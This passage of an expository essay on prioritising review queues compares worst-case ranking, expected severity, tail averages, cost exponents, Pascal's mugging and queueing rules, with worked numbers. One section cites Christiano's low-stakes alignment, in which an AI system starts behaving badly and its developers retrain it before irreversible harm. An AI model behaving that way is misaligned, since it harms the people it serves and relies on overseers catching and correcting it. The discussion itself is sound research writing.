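In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin on more general grounds. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, maximin would forbid ever crossing a street or driving over a bridge.

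Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin violates continuity, the principle that small changes in probability should not alone determine which decision we make. In a worst-case ranking, D stays at the top even if its chance of harm falls from one in ten thousand to one in a billion, which lowers its expected severity to 0.00001. It drops to the bottom only if the chance falls to exactly zero.

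Harsanyi was reviewing *A Theory of Justice*, in which the philosopher John Rawls named three conditions that make maximin plausible, rather than recommending it for every decision. The probabilities cannot be known or can be estimated only very unreliably, the person choosing cares little about gaining more than the minimum the rule guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept. The forty cases clearly fail the first condition because their probabilities are known. They also seem to fail the second, since the worst-case order gives up most of the protection against B and C. An organisation that a loss of 1,000 would bankrupt might meet the third, but meeting that condition alone is not enough.

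Harsanyi agreed that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but he thought it did so only when maximising expected utility would lead to much the same result. (Expected utility is broader than expected loss, because it can give a large loss more than proportional weight.) His underlying disagreement with Rawls was about whether a rational person can always assign probabilities. Harsanyi's traveller can judge a crash to be very unlikely, and most reviewers can make similar judgements because they have past cases to go by. With a new kind of harm they may have nothing to go by, which makes Rawls's first condition much easier to meet.

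In another of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin always favours the worst-off person, so the cancer patient would get the antibiotic. Rawls replied that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the same problem arises when a country allocates its medical staff.

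Rawls's reply does not support worst-case ranking, because a review queue is the kind of small-scale decision he excluded. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) also distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and defends the first without relying on the second. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) likewise traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, not to a mistake in decision theory. This leaves Harsanyi's case against maximin as a rule for uncertain choices largely intact, at least where reviewers have usable probabilities. Giocoli reports that by 1961 even Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

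### Averaging over the worst share

The tail average, also known as conditional value at risk or the superquantile, takes account of probability while still concentrating on bad outcomes. An assessor chooses a share s, such as 5%, and calculates

tail average = (1 ÷ s) × the sum of loss × probability over the worst outcomes.

The sum starts with the worst outcome and continues until the probabilities add up to s, counting only part of the last outcome's probability if necessary. For a case that causes a loss L with probability p and no loss otherwise, the result is p × L ÷ s if p is smaller than s, and L if it is not.

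In the worst 5% of outcomes for a type A case, 1% bring a loss of 1,000 and the other 4% bring no loss, so its tail average is 0.01 × 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200. Type B causes a loss of 60 throughout its worst 5%, and type C a loss of 20, so their tail averages are 60 and 20. Type D's is 0.0001 × 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which moves it from first place in the worst-case order to a tie with C. However, the ranking depends heavily on the share of outcomes averaged.

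| Share of worst outcomes | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 18 | 1 | B, C, A, D |
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 20 | 5 | B, A, C, D |
| 5% | 200 | 60 | 20 | 20 | A, B, then C and D level |
| 1% | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 100 | A, D, B, C |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 1,000 | A and D level, then B, C |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 10,000 | D, A, B, C |

At a share of 100%, the tail average is the expected severity, and at 0.01% it equals the worst-case severity for all four types. A ranks above B when the share is below about 17%, but D ranks first only below 0.1%. With a share of 5% and twenty reviews, reviewers would check all the A and B cases. They would prevent 400 of the 590 units of expected loss and leave a 0.1% chance of a loss of 1,000 or more.

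This is an attractive result, but the tail average still depends on accurate estimates for rare events, as Cui and colleagues point out. When a case's chance of harm is smaller than the chosen share, its tail average is its expected severity divided by that share, so an error in the probability changes the tail average by the same factor. If D's true chance were 0.3%, its tail average at a 5% share would be 600 instead of 20, and it would rank first.

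Scoring cases one at a time can also overstate the danger from a group of them. With a tail share of 5%, the tail averages of ten A cases add up to 2,000, but the tail average of their combined loss is only about 1,090, because the cases are independent and seldom go wrong together. An organisation worried about a ruinous total loss should therefore calculate the tail average for the whole queue.

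### How far the assessor imagines

Maximin assumes a fixed list of outcomes. In a real case, the reviewer has to make that list, and the worst-case score depends on how far they trace the consequences. A wrong figure in an invoice might mean a late payment, which might lose the supplier a contract and put it out of business. Two reviewers can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree, because one stops at the late payment and records a loss of 20, while the other continues to the business failure and records 10,000.

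The more imaginative the assessors are, the more cases tie for the highest score. If thirty of the forty cases tied and reviewers had time for twenty, the score would exclude ten cases, and something else, perhaps the order of arrival, would determine which twenty of the thirty were reviewed. If all forty tied, picking twenty at random would prevent 295 units of expected loss on average. That is less than the 480 prevented by ranking by expected severity, but much more than the 110 prevented by the original worst-case ranking.

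Rawls broke ties in his theory of justice by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. The equivalent for a review queue would be to compare each case's second-worst outcome. This would not help with the forty cases, because the second-worst outcome in each is no loss.

Experience does little to correct a worst-case score. Ten thousand harmless D cases would be good evidence that the chance of harm is low, but they would not show that a loss of 10,000 is impossible, so the score would not change. In practice, once a vivid story has moved a case up the queue, hardly anything can move it back down. Savage's ladder has the same problem.

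### A cut-off without a number

Assessors who use a reasonable worst case try to avoid this by leaving out far-fetched outcomes. Savage faced a similar problem in deciding whose opinions a group should take into account. According to Giocoli, he called the question of which opinions count as reasonable "a real difficulty of the theory". For a single case, leaving out far-fetched outcomes amounts to setting a minimum probability, though assessors seldom state it as a number.

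In the forty cases, the ranking depends heavily on that number. If assessors ignore any outcome with a chance below 0.005%, type D keeps its score of 10,000 and comes first. If they ignore anything below 0.02%, D scores zero and comes last. With a cut-off of 2%, A drops to zero as well. Two careful assessors could easily apply cut-offs of 0.005% and 0.02% without knowing that they disagreed. The jump that Harsanyi objected to now comes at the cut-off instead of at zero.

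Whether a loss falls below the cut-off also depends on whether its probability is measured per case or across a year's cases. A loss with a 1 in 10,000 chance may seem far-fetched to an assessor looking at a single case, but an organisation that handles 10,000 such cases a year has a 63% chance of suffering at least one such loss in that time. If its assessors apply the cut-off to each case separately, they can dismiss a harm that the organisation should expect about once a year.

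The way assessors describe outcomes can also change the result. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1% and an A case could cause its loss of 1,000 in twenty ways, each with a chance of 0.05%. Each way falls below the cut-off, although together they have a chance of 1%. Assessors can avoid this by asking for the chance of a loss of at least that size. The reasonable worst case then becomes a percentile, the largest loss that has at least a 0.1% chance of being reached or exceeded. The percentile does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are. If the A case also had a 0.05% chance of causing a loss of a million, its reasonable worst case would still be 1,000, even though its expected severity would have risen by 500. The tail average would include the larger loss.

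A single probability cut-off for losses of all sizes is hard to defend. With a cut-off of 0.1%, assessors would count a loss of 20 with a chance of 0.2% but ignore a loss of ten million with a chance of 0.09%. Most people would want a lower cut-off for the larger loss. If the cut-off is inversely proportional to the loss, an outcome counts only when its probability multiplied by its loss exceeds a fixed amount. For cases with one possible loss, like the forty here, this amount is a minimum expected severity.

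## Whether error costs scale with the worst outcome

People who know the odds may still want to rank cases by their worst outcome, because they think the worst outcomes do harm beyond the direct loss. A loss of 1,000 that closes a business may harm its owners, staff and customers far more than ten losses of 100 spread over several years. If so, the expected severities in the forty cases understate the value of checking types A and D.

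### An argument in three steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A case that reviewers miss can end in its worst outcome.
2. The worst outcome costs far more than its direct harm, because it is irreversible, ruins the organisation or destroys trust in it.
3. Reviewers should therefore check cases in the order of their worst outcomes.

The opening premise is true of almost any case, but it means only that the outcome is possible. About one in ten thousand missed D cases causes a loss of 10,000, and the rest do no harm. Expected severity already counts that one case. The premise supports the conclusion only if we read "can" as "will", which is an easy mistake to make after a disaster, when everyone knows how the missed case ended.

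The premise about cost rests on three reasons: irreversibility, ruin and lost trust. Irreversibility is a reason to give large losses extra weight only if they are harder to undo than small ones, and a leaked phone number is irreversible just as a leaked medical record is. Ruin depends on a threshold. Once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the organisation, a still larger one may cost it nothing more, although its creditors and customers can lose more. Trust may depend less on the size of a loss than on how many people notice it. A bank that sends out a thousand wrong statements could lose more trust than one that loses a large sum on a private deal.

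Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. D is a hundred times less likely than A to cause a loss, so the two deserve equal priority only if D's loss costs a hundred times as much. D's direct harm is only ten times as large as A's, and whether its cost could plausibly be another ten times larger depends on how cost grows with harm.

### Costs that grow faster than harm

A simple model sets the cost of a harm of size L at Lᵏ, where k is the *cost exponent*. If k is 1, the cost equals the size of the harm. A harm ten times as large costs about 32 times as much if k is 1.5, and 100 times as much if k is 2. The expected cost of a case is then p × Lᵏ, where p is the probability of the harm.

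| Cost exponent | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 18 | 1 | B, C, A, D |
| 1.25 | 56 | 83 | 38 | 10 | B, A, C, D |
| 1.5 | 316 | 232 | 80 | 100 | A, B, D, C |
| 1.75 | 1,778 | 647 | 170 | 1,000 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 360 | 10,000 | A and D level, then B, C |
| 2.25 | 56,234 | 5,010 | 761 | 100,000 | D, A, B, C |

Costs can be compared only within a row, because each exponent puts them on a different scale. A overtakes C when 0.01 × 1,000ᵏ equals 0.9 × 20ᵏ, which simplifies to 50ᵏ = 90, so k is about 1.15. By the same method, A overtakes B at about 1.39. D overtakes C at about 1.47, B at about 1.66 and A at exactly 2. When k is above 2, ranking by expected cost gives the same order as ranking by worst case.

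With twenty reviews, reviewers would check all the A and B cases for any exponent between about 1.15 and 1.66. Costs that rise moderately faster than losses therefore justify moving A up, but not checking D. D displaces B only when a tenfold loss costs at least about 46 times as much.

The exponent of 2 also depends on these probabilities. If D's chance of harm were one in a million, D would overtake A only at an exponent of 4, where a loss ten times as large costs ten thousand times as much. At one in a billion, the exponent would have to be 7. The worst-case order puts D first at all of these probabilities, so no single exponent can justify that order for every queue.

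An organisation can roughly estimate its own exponent by asking what is the largest guaranteed loss it would accept to remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so a limit of 10 implies an exponent of 1, a limit of about 46 implies 1.5, and a limit of 100 implies 2. Managers who think D should come first should therefore be willing to accept a guaranteed loss of more than ten times the expected loss to protect against A.

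### A fixed surcharge for ruin

A better model of ruin may add a fixed cost K to any loss of 1,000 or more. The expected costs of B and C then stay at 30 and 18, while A's becomes 10 + 0.01K and D's becomes 1 + 0.0001K.

A overtakes C when the surcharge K reaches 800, and B when K reaches 2,000. D overtakes C at 170,000 and B at 290,000, but it never overtakes A, because A is a hundred times more likely than D to incur the surcharge. An organisation that mainly fears ruin should start with the cases most likely to ruin it, since the size of the loss beyond the point of ruin hardly matters.

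The ranking also depends on where the threshold for ruin lies. If the organisation could survive a loss of 1,000 but not one of 10,000, only D would carry the surcharge. D would then rank above A once the surcharge exceeded 90,000, above C at 170,000 and above B at 290,000. To put D first, the managers would have to believe that ruin adds more than 29 times the direct loss of 10,000. They may believe that, but they could accept that ruin costs "far more than its direct harm" without believing it.

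### When rare losses dominate the average

The examples so far give each case one possible loss, but many real cases could cause a small loss, a large one or a much larger one. Losses have a *heavy tail* when their probability falls slowly as their size grows. Rare, large losses can then make up most of the average loss.

Suppose a case could cause a loss of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without limit, and each tenfold increase in the loss divides its probability by the same number. If that number is 20, the probability of losing 10 is 1/20, of losing 100 is 1/400, and so on.

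| Probability divided by, at each step | Expected loss from sizes up to 1,000 | Up to 1 million | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | No limit |
| 5 | 14 | 126 | No limit |

If losses become 12 times less likely with each tenfold increase in size, a third of the expected loss comes from losses above a million. If they become only 10 times less likely, every tenfold step contributes the same amount and the expected loss is infinite. A team with a thousand past cases of this second kind would probably have seen no loss above 1,000 and might estimate the expected severity at about 3. Expected severity also can't rank two cases against each other when it is infinite for both.

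Heavy tails are worse when costs rise faster than size. With a cost exponent of 1.5, each step up in size multiplies the cost by about 32 but divides the probability by only 20, so the total in the top row also has no limit.

Climate economists have argued over whether their subject has this problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers a society that has to estimate from limited data how strongly the climate will respond to its emissions. Even if outcomes would follow a bell curve once the strength of the response was known, uncertainty about that strength gives the distribution a fatter tail, because every unusually strong response remains possible. The chance of a disaster then shrinks only as a power of its size. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

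In Weitzman's model, the harm grows exponentially because an extra unit of consumption becomes enormously valuable to people who have almost nothing. To keep the answer finite, he assumes a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much a society would give up for a small cut in the risk of its own end. His *dismal theorem* states that the price of uncertainty rises without limit as the amount society would give up rises.

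In his numerical example, the amount is 1,000 times consumption per person. Society should then be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If the amount is 100 times consumption, roughly what Weitzman uses for an individual life, the formula gives 33%. The answer depends heavily on this multiple, and nobody knows the right one for a whole civilisation.

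The economist William Nordhaus replied that the dismal theorem holds only under unusual conditions. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the issue with a rule on how far from a fault line people must build. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance and require a distance of 100 metres. They then repeat the analysis with lower cut-offs, such as 0.1% and 0.01%. If the distance barely changes, the rarer earthquakes are irrelevant. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, they matter, but there is still a best distance. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing, perhaps to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, so there would be no best distance. Reviewers could test a queue the same way, by adding rarer outcomes to each case and seeing whether the order settles.

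Nordhaus shows that a heavy tail produces the dismal result only if it is heavy enough relative to how fast harm grows. He looked for such a tail in the economic declines of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If the tail's heaviness is set at a round figure close to his estimates, the dismal result requires risk aversion of at least 4 on a scale where Weitzman suggests 2. This is reassuring about wars and depressions, but Weitzman is concerned with events unlike any in the record, and past declines provide little evidence about those.

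Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody can do anything about the worst asteroids, for example, they should not affect the choice of policy. By the same reasoning, cases that nobody can correct have a review value of zero.

Replying to an earlier version of this critique, Weitzman (2009) argues in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that almost any formula can fit the damage economists assume at low temperatures, and that formulas which agree there can differ enormously at high ones. The choice of cost exponent could cause the same problem in a review queue. Suppose one organisation puts the cost of a loss of L at L + L² ÷ 10,000 and another puts it at L + L³ ÷ 10,000,000. Both formulas are within 1% of the loss itself for losses of 20 and 60, and both give 1,100 for a loss of 1,000. For a loss of 10,000, the first gives 20,000 and the second gives 110,000.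 D's expected cost is therefore 2 under the first formula and 11 under the second, where it is level with A's. Years of records on A, B and C losses would not show which formula was right.

Losses in most review queues are probably limited. Weitzman restricts the theorem to open-ended risks and notes that a risk to one small part of someone's assets has a natural limit. A wrong invoice can rarely cost a company much more than the invoice amount, but the harm from missing a case of a new infectious disease has no obvious limit.

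Even for open-ended risks, Weitzman considers how likely a catastrophe is as well as how bad it could be. He lists asteroids, pandemics and several other threats as perhaps comparable to climate change at their worst, but he worries more about climate change because he thinks a climate catastrophe is much more likely. By his admittedly crude figures, a climate cataclysm within two centuries is about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid strike.

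### Precaution against catastrophe

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense for regulators to take precautions against the worst-case scenarios. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians may delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later, and regulators sometimes have no probabilities to work with.

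These grounds support different remedies. If people underestimate the expected value of a catastrophe, they should calculate it properly, which favors ranking by expected severity. The temptation to delay is a reason to set the order of review in advance, so that managers can't keep postponing checks whose benefits nobody sees. Only the lack of probabilities gives any support to ranking by the worst outcome, and maximin's difficulties apply there too. Sunstein's principle is therefore easier to accept as advice to take some precautions than as a way to sort a whole queue.

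A companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), treats irreversible harm separately. It recommends that regulators who lack information about such a harm buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. A bank does this when it holds a suspicious payment for a day.

Whether an option is worth its cost still depends on the probability of harm. Suppose that holding a payment for a day costs 1, and that 80% of harmful payments are identified in that time and can still be stopped. Holding a type A payment prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Holding a type D payment prevents an expected loss of only 0.8, which is less than the cost of the delay, even though its possible loss is ten times as large.

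### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected severity also has a problem if harms can be arbitrarily large. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who sees a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has the power and will keep his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

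The problem first appeared in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), which used a threat instead of a promise. Yudkowsky considers a standard way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. Because a gigantic number can have a short description, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. In his notation, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is far too large to write out.

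In a review queue, a case with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of doing 1,000 quadrillion units of harm would have an expected severity of 100 and rank above every B case. Worst-case ranking does not avoid this problem, because it would put the case first whatever its probability.

Tiny probabilities also cause problems for other rules. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten while cutting the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything.

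The paradox also applies to harms. Suppose a harm that is certain to happen is repeatedly made ten times as large and very slightly less likely. If every step makes matters worse, the harm eventually becomes practically impossible yet worse than the original. Beckstead and Thomas call a rule that accepts this result *reckless*. Under a *timid* rule, there is a step at which no increase in the harm could outweigh a slight fall in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z, which would make some queues impossible to sort.

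In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) asks whether to make significant sacrifices to very slightly lower the chance of extremely bad outcomes. People who want to avoid making such sacrifices have several options.

One option is to limit how bad any outcome can count as. This makes a rule timid, because two harms at the limit count as equally bad and the rule can rank them only by probability. The limit is natural for an organisation's own money, since it can't lose more than it has. It is harder to defend for suffering. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of bad life become any less bad as they add up.

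Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, which a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* says would protect against Pascal's mugger. This requires choosing a cut-off, which is also the difficulty in defining a reasonable worst case. Weitzman objects to such cut-offs in climate economics because they treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

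A third answer is that larger claims deserve lower probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", reasoning that very few people can decide the fate of enormous numbers of others. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number of people at stake grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising that number. According to Wikipedia's article on Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead someone to dismiss such a claim even when it is probable enough to act on.

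*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* generalizes the requirement with an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", under which probability multiplied by utility must stay below some limit for every event. The limit has to cover combined events as well as single ones, because limited contributions can still add up to an unlimited total. This happens when each tenfold rise in loss divides the probability by 10, so that every size of loss adds the same amount to the expected loss.

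Risk aversion can explain why people turn down long shots at a huge gain, but it makes the problem worse for harms because it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The idea behind the leverage penalty is probably the most useful one for most review teams. Anyone can describe a harm as ten times larger without new evidence, so a larger description alone should not raise a case's expected severity.

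### Errors that people can correct later

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. If an AI system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers have time to collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens, so they don't need to anticipate every dangerous decision.

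His formal version limits how far the system's total results may fall short of those of an ideal system:

shortfall ≤ a constant × ρ × d × √T.

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, d is the number of decisions before the system can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. Because the limit grows with the square root of T, the limit on the shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. If the constant is 1, ρ is 60 and d is 20, the limit over a million decisions is 60 × 20 × 1,000 = 1.2 million, or 1.2 per decision. If ρ is 10,000 instead, the limit is 200 per decision. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for some simple learning problems, but Christiano relies on a heuristic argument for neural networks.

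Ranking by expected severity seems to be enough when a team can learn from early mistakes without serious harm. A team that reviews refund claims can miss a few, notice a pattern and change its estimates, and the early mistakes cost little compared with a year's work. A team whose first miss could release a dangerous pathogen can't learn that way, so it needs some protection against the worst outcome from the start. Probability still determines which cases need that protection most.

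Whether a queue is low-stakes depends on ρ × d, the damage possible before anyone can correct the mistake, as well as the worst single case. Each B case can lose at most 60, but if twenty go through before anyone notices a problem, the loss could reach 1,200, more than one A case can cause.

### Small losses with a common cause

The chance of a ruinous loss depends on whether the cases go wrong together. Suppose a company would be ruined by losing 1,000 in a month and has twenty B cases waiting, each with a 50% chance of losing 60. At least seventeen must go wrong to ruin it. If the cases are independent, the chance of that is about 0.13%. If they are invoices that all use the same exchange rate, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, then either all twenty go wrong or none do, and the company has a 50% chance of losing 1,200. The expected loss is 600 either way.

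Scoring each case by its worst outcome doesn't reflect the difference. Each invoice scores 60, so a single A case with a score of 1,000 ranks above all twenty, even though it has only a 1% chance of ruining the company. Expected severity doesn't reflect the difference either, because it stays at 30 for each invoice, but it does rank the invoices above the A case.

A cost exponent also leaves out most of the cost if reviewers apply it to each case separately. With an exponent of 2, the twenty expected costs add up to 36,000. Applying the exponent to the month's total loss instead gives an expected cost of 378,000 if the invoices are independent and 720,000 if they share the exchange rate. Even without a common cause, small losses can together cost far more than the sum of their separate costs.

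The common cause also makes the first check more valuable. If a reviewer who checks one invoice would discover the wrong rate and correct all twenty, that check prevents an expected loss of 600 instead of 30, and the other nineteen checks add nothing. Reviewers can score the cases correctly only if they look for shared causes first.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if nothing important can change quickly, the situation could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each of which people fail to understand. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a researcher's note on his distinction, considers a catastrophe that requires a hundred preconditions, none of them harmful alone. It tentatively suggests treating each precondition as a harm itself, which would make the problem low-stakes.

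Giving each case an equal score would at least put them all above zero, but it would still hide how close the catastrophe is. Blocking any one of the hundred prevents it, so a reviewer who knows that the other ninety-nine are already in place should put the last one at the top of the queue. If the reviewer saw only that case, they would have no reason to check it.

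## Waiting times, false alarms and emergency triage

In the examples so far, a case's place in the order matters only if reviewers run out of time before they reach it. In many queues the harm also grows while the case waits. A thief can keep using a stolen card until someone blocks it, and an untreated infection gets worse by the hour. Even if reviewers get to every case in such a queue, taking the cases in the wrong order can allow a lot of avoidable harm.

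Moving one case forward delays every case it overtakes. Suppose twenty-one cases are waiting and each review takes an hour. Twenty of them lose an expected 3 units for every hour they wait. The other has a one in ten thousand chance of losing 10,000 units an hour, so its expected loss is 1 unit an hour. Ranking by worst case moves it from the back of the queue to the front. It waits 20 fewer hours, which reduces its expected loss by 20 units, but the other twenty cases each wait an hour longer, which adds 60. Total expected loss rises by 40 units, even though every case still gets reviewed.

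### Delay cost times speed

The standard rule for such queues is the *cμ rule* (pronounced "c mu"), under which the reviewer always takes the case with the highest c × μ. Here c is the cost of keeping a case waiting per unit of time, and μ is the number of such cases a reviewer could finish per unit of time. Cox and Smith showed in 1961 that this rule is optimal when there is one reviewer and the cost of delay grows in proportion to the wait, as Cai and Zychlinski recount in *When AI Is Not Enough*, a paper on scheduling radiologists.

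Comparing two neighbouring cases shows why the rule works. Case X costs 12 for each hour it waits and takes two hours to review. Case Y costs 5 an hour and takes half an hour. If the reviewer starts with X, Y waits two more hours, at a cost of 10. If the reviewer starts with Y, X waits half an hour more, at a cost of 6. Y should therefore go first, although X is more than twice as urgent. The rule gives the same answer, because X scores 12 × 0.5 = 6 and Y scores 5 × 2 = 10. Whenever two neighbours are in the wrong order by this score, swapping them lowers the total cost.

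The score has the same form as review value, but uses harm per hour of waiting instead of the total harm a review prevents. The two are even closer when cases can leave the queue on their own, as when patients give up and go home. Theorists then use c × μ ÷ θ, where θ is the rate at which cases leave. A patient who leaves at a rate of 0.5 an hour stays for two hours on average, so c ÷ θ is the average total harm from waiting if nobody ever sees that patient.

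### Delay costs that rise

The tenth hour of waiting often does more harm than the first. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) gives the example of the Christchurch mosque attack, whose livestream spread on Facebook before the company could step in. The generalised cμ rule therefore replaces the fixed c with the harm the next moment of waiting would do, given how long the case has already waited.

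If the total cost of a wait of t hours is ½ × c × t², the cost grows at a rate of c × t per hour, and the score becomes c × μ × t. A case's score now rises as it waits, so even a mild case eventually reaches the front. Under the simple rule, it could wait indefinitely while more urgent cases kept arriving.

In a simulation of content moderation, Lee and colleagues gave toxic comments different delay costs and review speeds depending on which group of people each comment mentioned. For a reviewer who knows a comment's true class, multiplying its delay cost by its review speed gives its score per unit of time waited.

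| Comment | Delay cost (c) | Review speed (μ) | c × μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions men | 12 | 110 | 1,320 |
| Toxic, mentions white people | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Toxic, mentions Black people | 22 | 30 | 660 |
| Toxic, mentions women | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Toxic, mentions LGBTQ people | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| Not toxic, any group | 1 | 150 | 150 |

Toxic comments about LGBTQ people have the highest delay cost of any toxic class but the lowest priority, because they take so long to review. Under heavy load, the rule keeps c × μ × t roughly equal across classes, so these comments would wait about 3.5 times as long as toxic comments about men. This minimises the total cost as the researchers defined it. A platform that set the high delay cost to protect a group might be unhappy with this outcome, and would have to raise the cost further or speed up those reviews.

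### Cases with the wrong label

In practice, nobody knows a case's true class until a person has reviewed it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are severe, and a classifier flags 90% of the severe cases (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged (its *specificity*). It flags 45 severe cases and 95 harmless ones, so only 32% of the flagged cases are severe. Of the 860 unflagged cases, 5 are severe.

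A naive version of the rule treats every predicted label as correct. Suppose the delay cost is 10 for a severe case and 1 for a harmless one, and reviews take equally long. Under the naive rule, an unflagged case goes first only after it has waited ten times as long as the oldest flagged case. Lee and colleagues instead give each predicted class the average true delay cost of its cases. The flagged class then has a delay cost of (45 × 10 + 95 × 1) ÷ 140 = 3.9, and the unflagged class (5 × 10 + 855 × 1) ÷ 860 = 1.05, so an unflagged case goes first once it has waited 3.7 times as long as the oldest flagged case. They average the review times in the same way.

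The naive rule is a mild form of worst-case ranking, since it treats every flagged case as severe. The corrected rule accounts for how likely a flagged case is to be severe. Lee and colleagues prove that, if delay costs rise steeply enough, no other way of scheduling the predicted classes has a lower cost in the limit where the workload approaches the reviewers' capacity. They also prove a key step that the best-known argument for the generalised rule, from 1995, had left unproved.

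To test the correction, they simulated a reviewer working through real comments on online news articles. The program was given the group each comment mentioned and predicted whether the comment was toxic, using a fine-tuned language model that was 88% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on its worst class. They averaged costs over 50,000 runs and compared each rule with an "oracle" that used the true classes. The corrected rule closed about 30% of the gap between the naive rule and the oracle, but total cost fell by much less than 30%. For example, if the oracle's cost were 100 and the naive rule's 110, the corrected rule's would be about 107.

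The gain persisted in two further tests with traffic the rules had not been designed for. Lee and colleagues also trained a scheduler by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Across 672 settings, its average cost ranged from about 8 with the best setting to more than 60 in the worst tenth. The simple corrected rule beat the best of these schedulers, closing 60% to 70% of its gap to the oracle.

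Accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a classifier. Among 500 variants of the language model, some with similar accuracy differed by 15% to 20% in predicted queueing cost, and some less accurate variants had lower predicted costs than more accurate ones. The researchers chose the delay costs and review speeds themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how much a real platform would save. The rule also requires recent estimates of the error rates, which a sudden news event can make obsolete within hours.

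### How false alarms slow a queue

Ranking by worst-case severity tends to flag many cases. Some of the resulting delay falls on the severe cases themselves, because they share the front of the queue with false alarms.

Suppose one reviewer handles two classes of cases, flagged and unflagged. Cases arrive at random, at an average of 0.9 an hour. Review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, so the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. The reviewer takes flagged cases first, in order of arrival, but never interrupts a review. Severe cases are 5% of the total, and for now all of them are flagged.

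A new flagged case first has to wait for the review in progress, if there is one. With exponential times, a review that is under way has another hour to run on average, however long it has already taken, so this part of the wait averages 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 hours. The case must then wait for the flagged cases ahead of it. If W is the average wait, there are 0.9 × share flagged × W of them, each taking an hour. So W = 0.9 + 0.9 × share flagged × W, which gives

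wait for a flagged case = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × share flagged).

Unflagged cases wait ten times as long as flagged ones, because the general formula divides by a further 1 − 0.9.

| Share of cases flagged | False alarms per severe case | Wait if flagged (hours) | Wait if unflagged (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| 60% | 11 | 1.96 | 19.6 |
| 90% | 17 | 4.74 | 47.4 |
| 100% (no priorities) | 19 | 9 | – |

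The average wait over all cases is 9 hours in every row. Prioritizing some cases shortens their wait only by lengthening the wait for others, so flagging every case has no benefit.

The first false alarms add little to the wait for severe cases, though. Going from no false alarms to eleven per severe case adds only about an hour. Raising the share of cases flagged from 60% to 90% adds nearly three hours, and flagging the last tenth adds more than four. This is a reasonable argument for flagging generously, up to a point.

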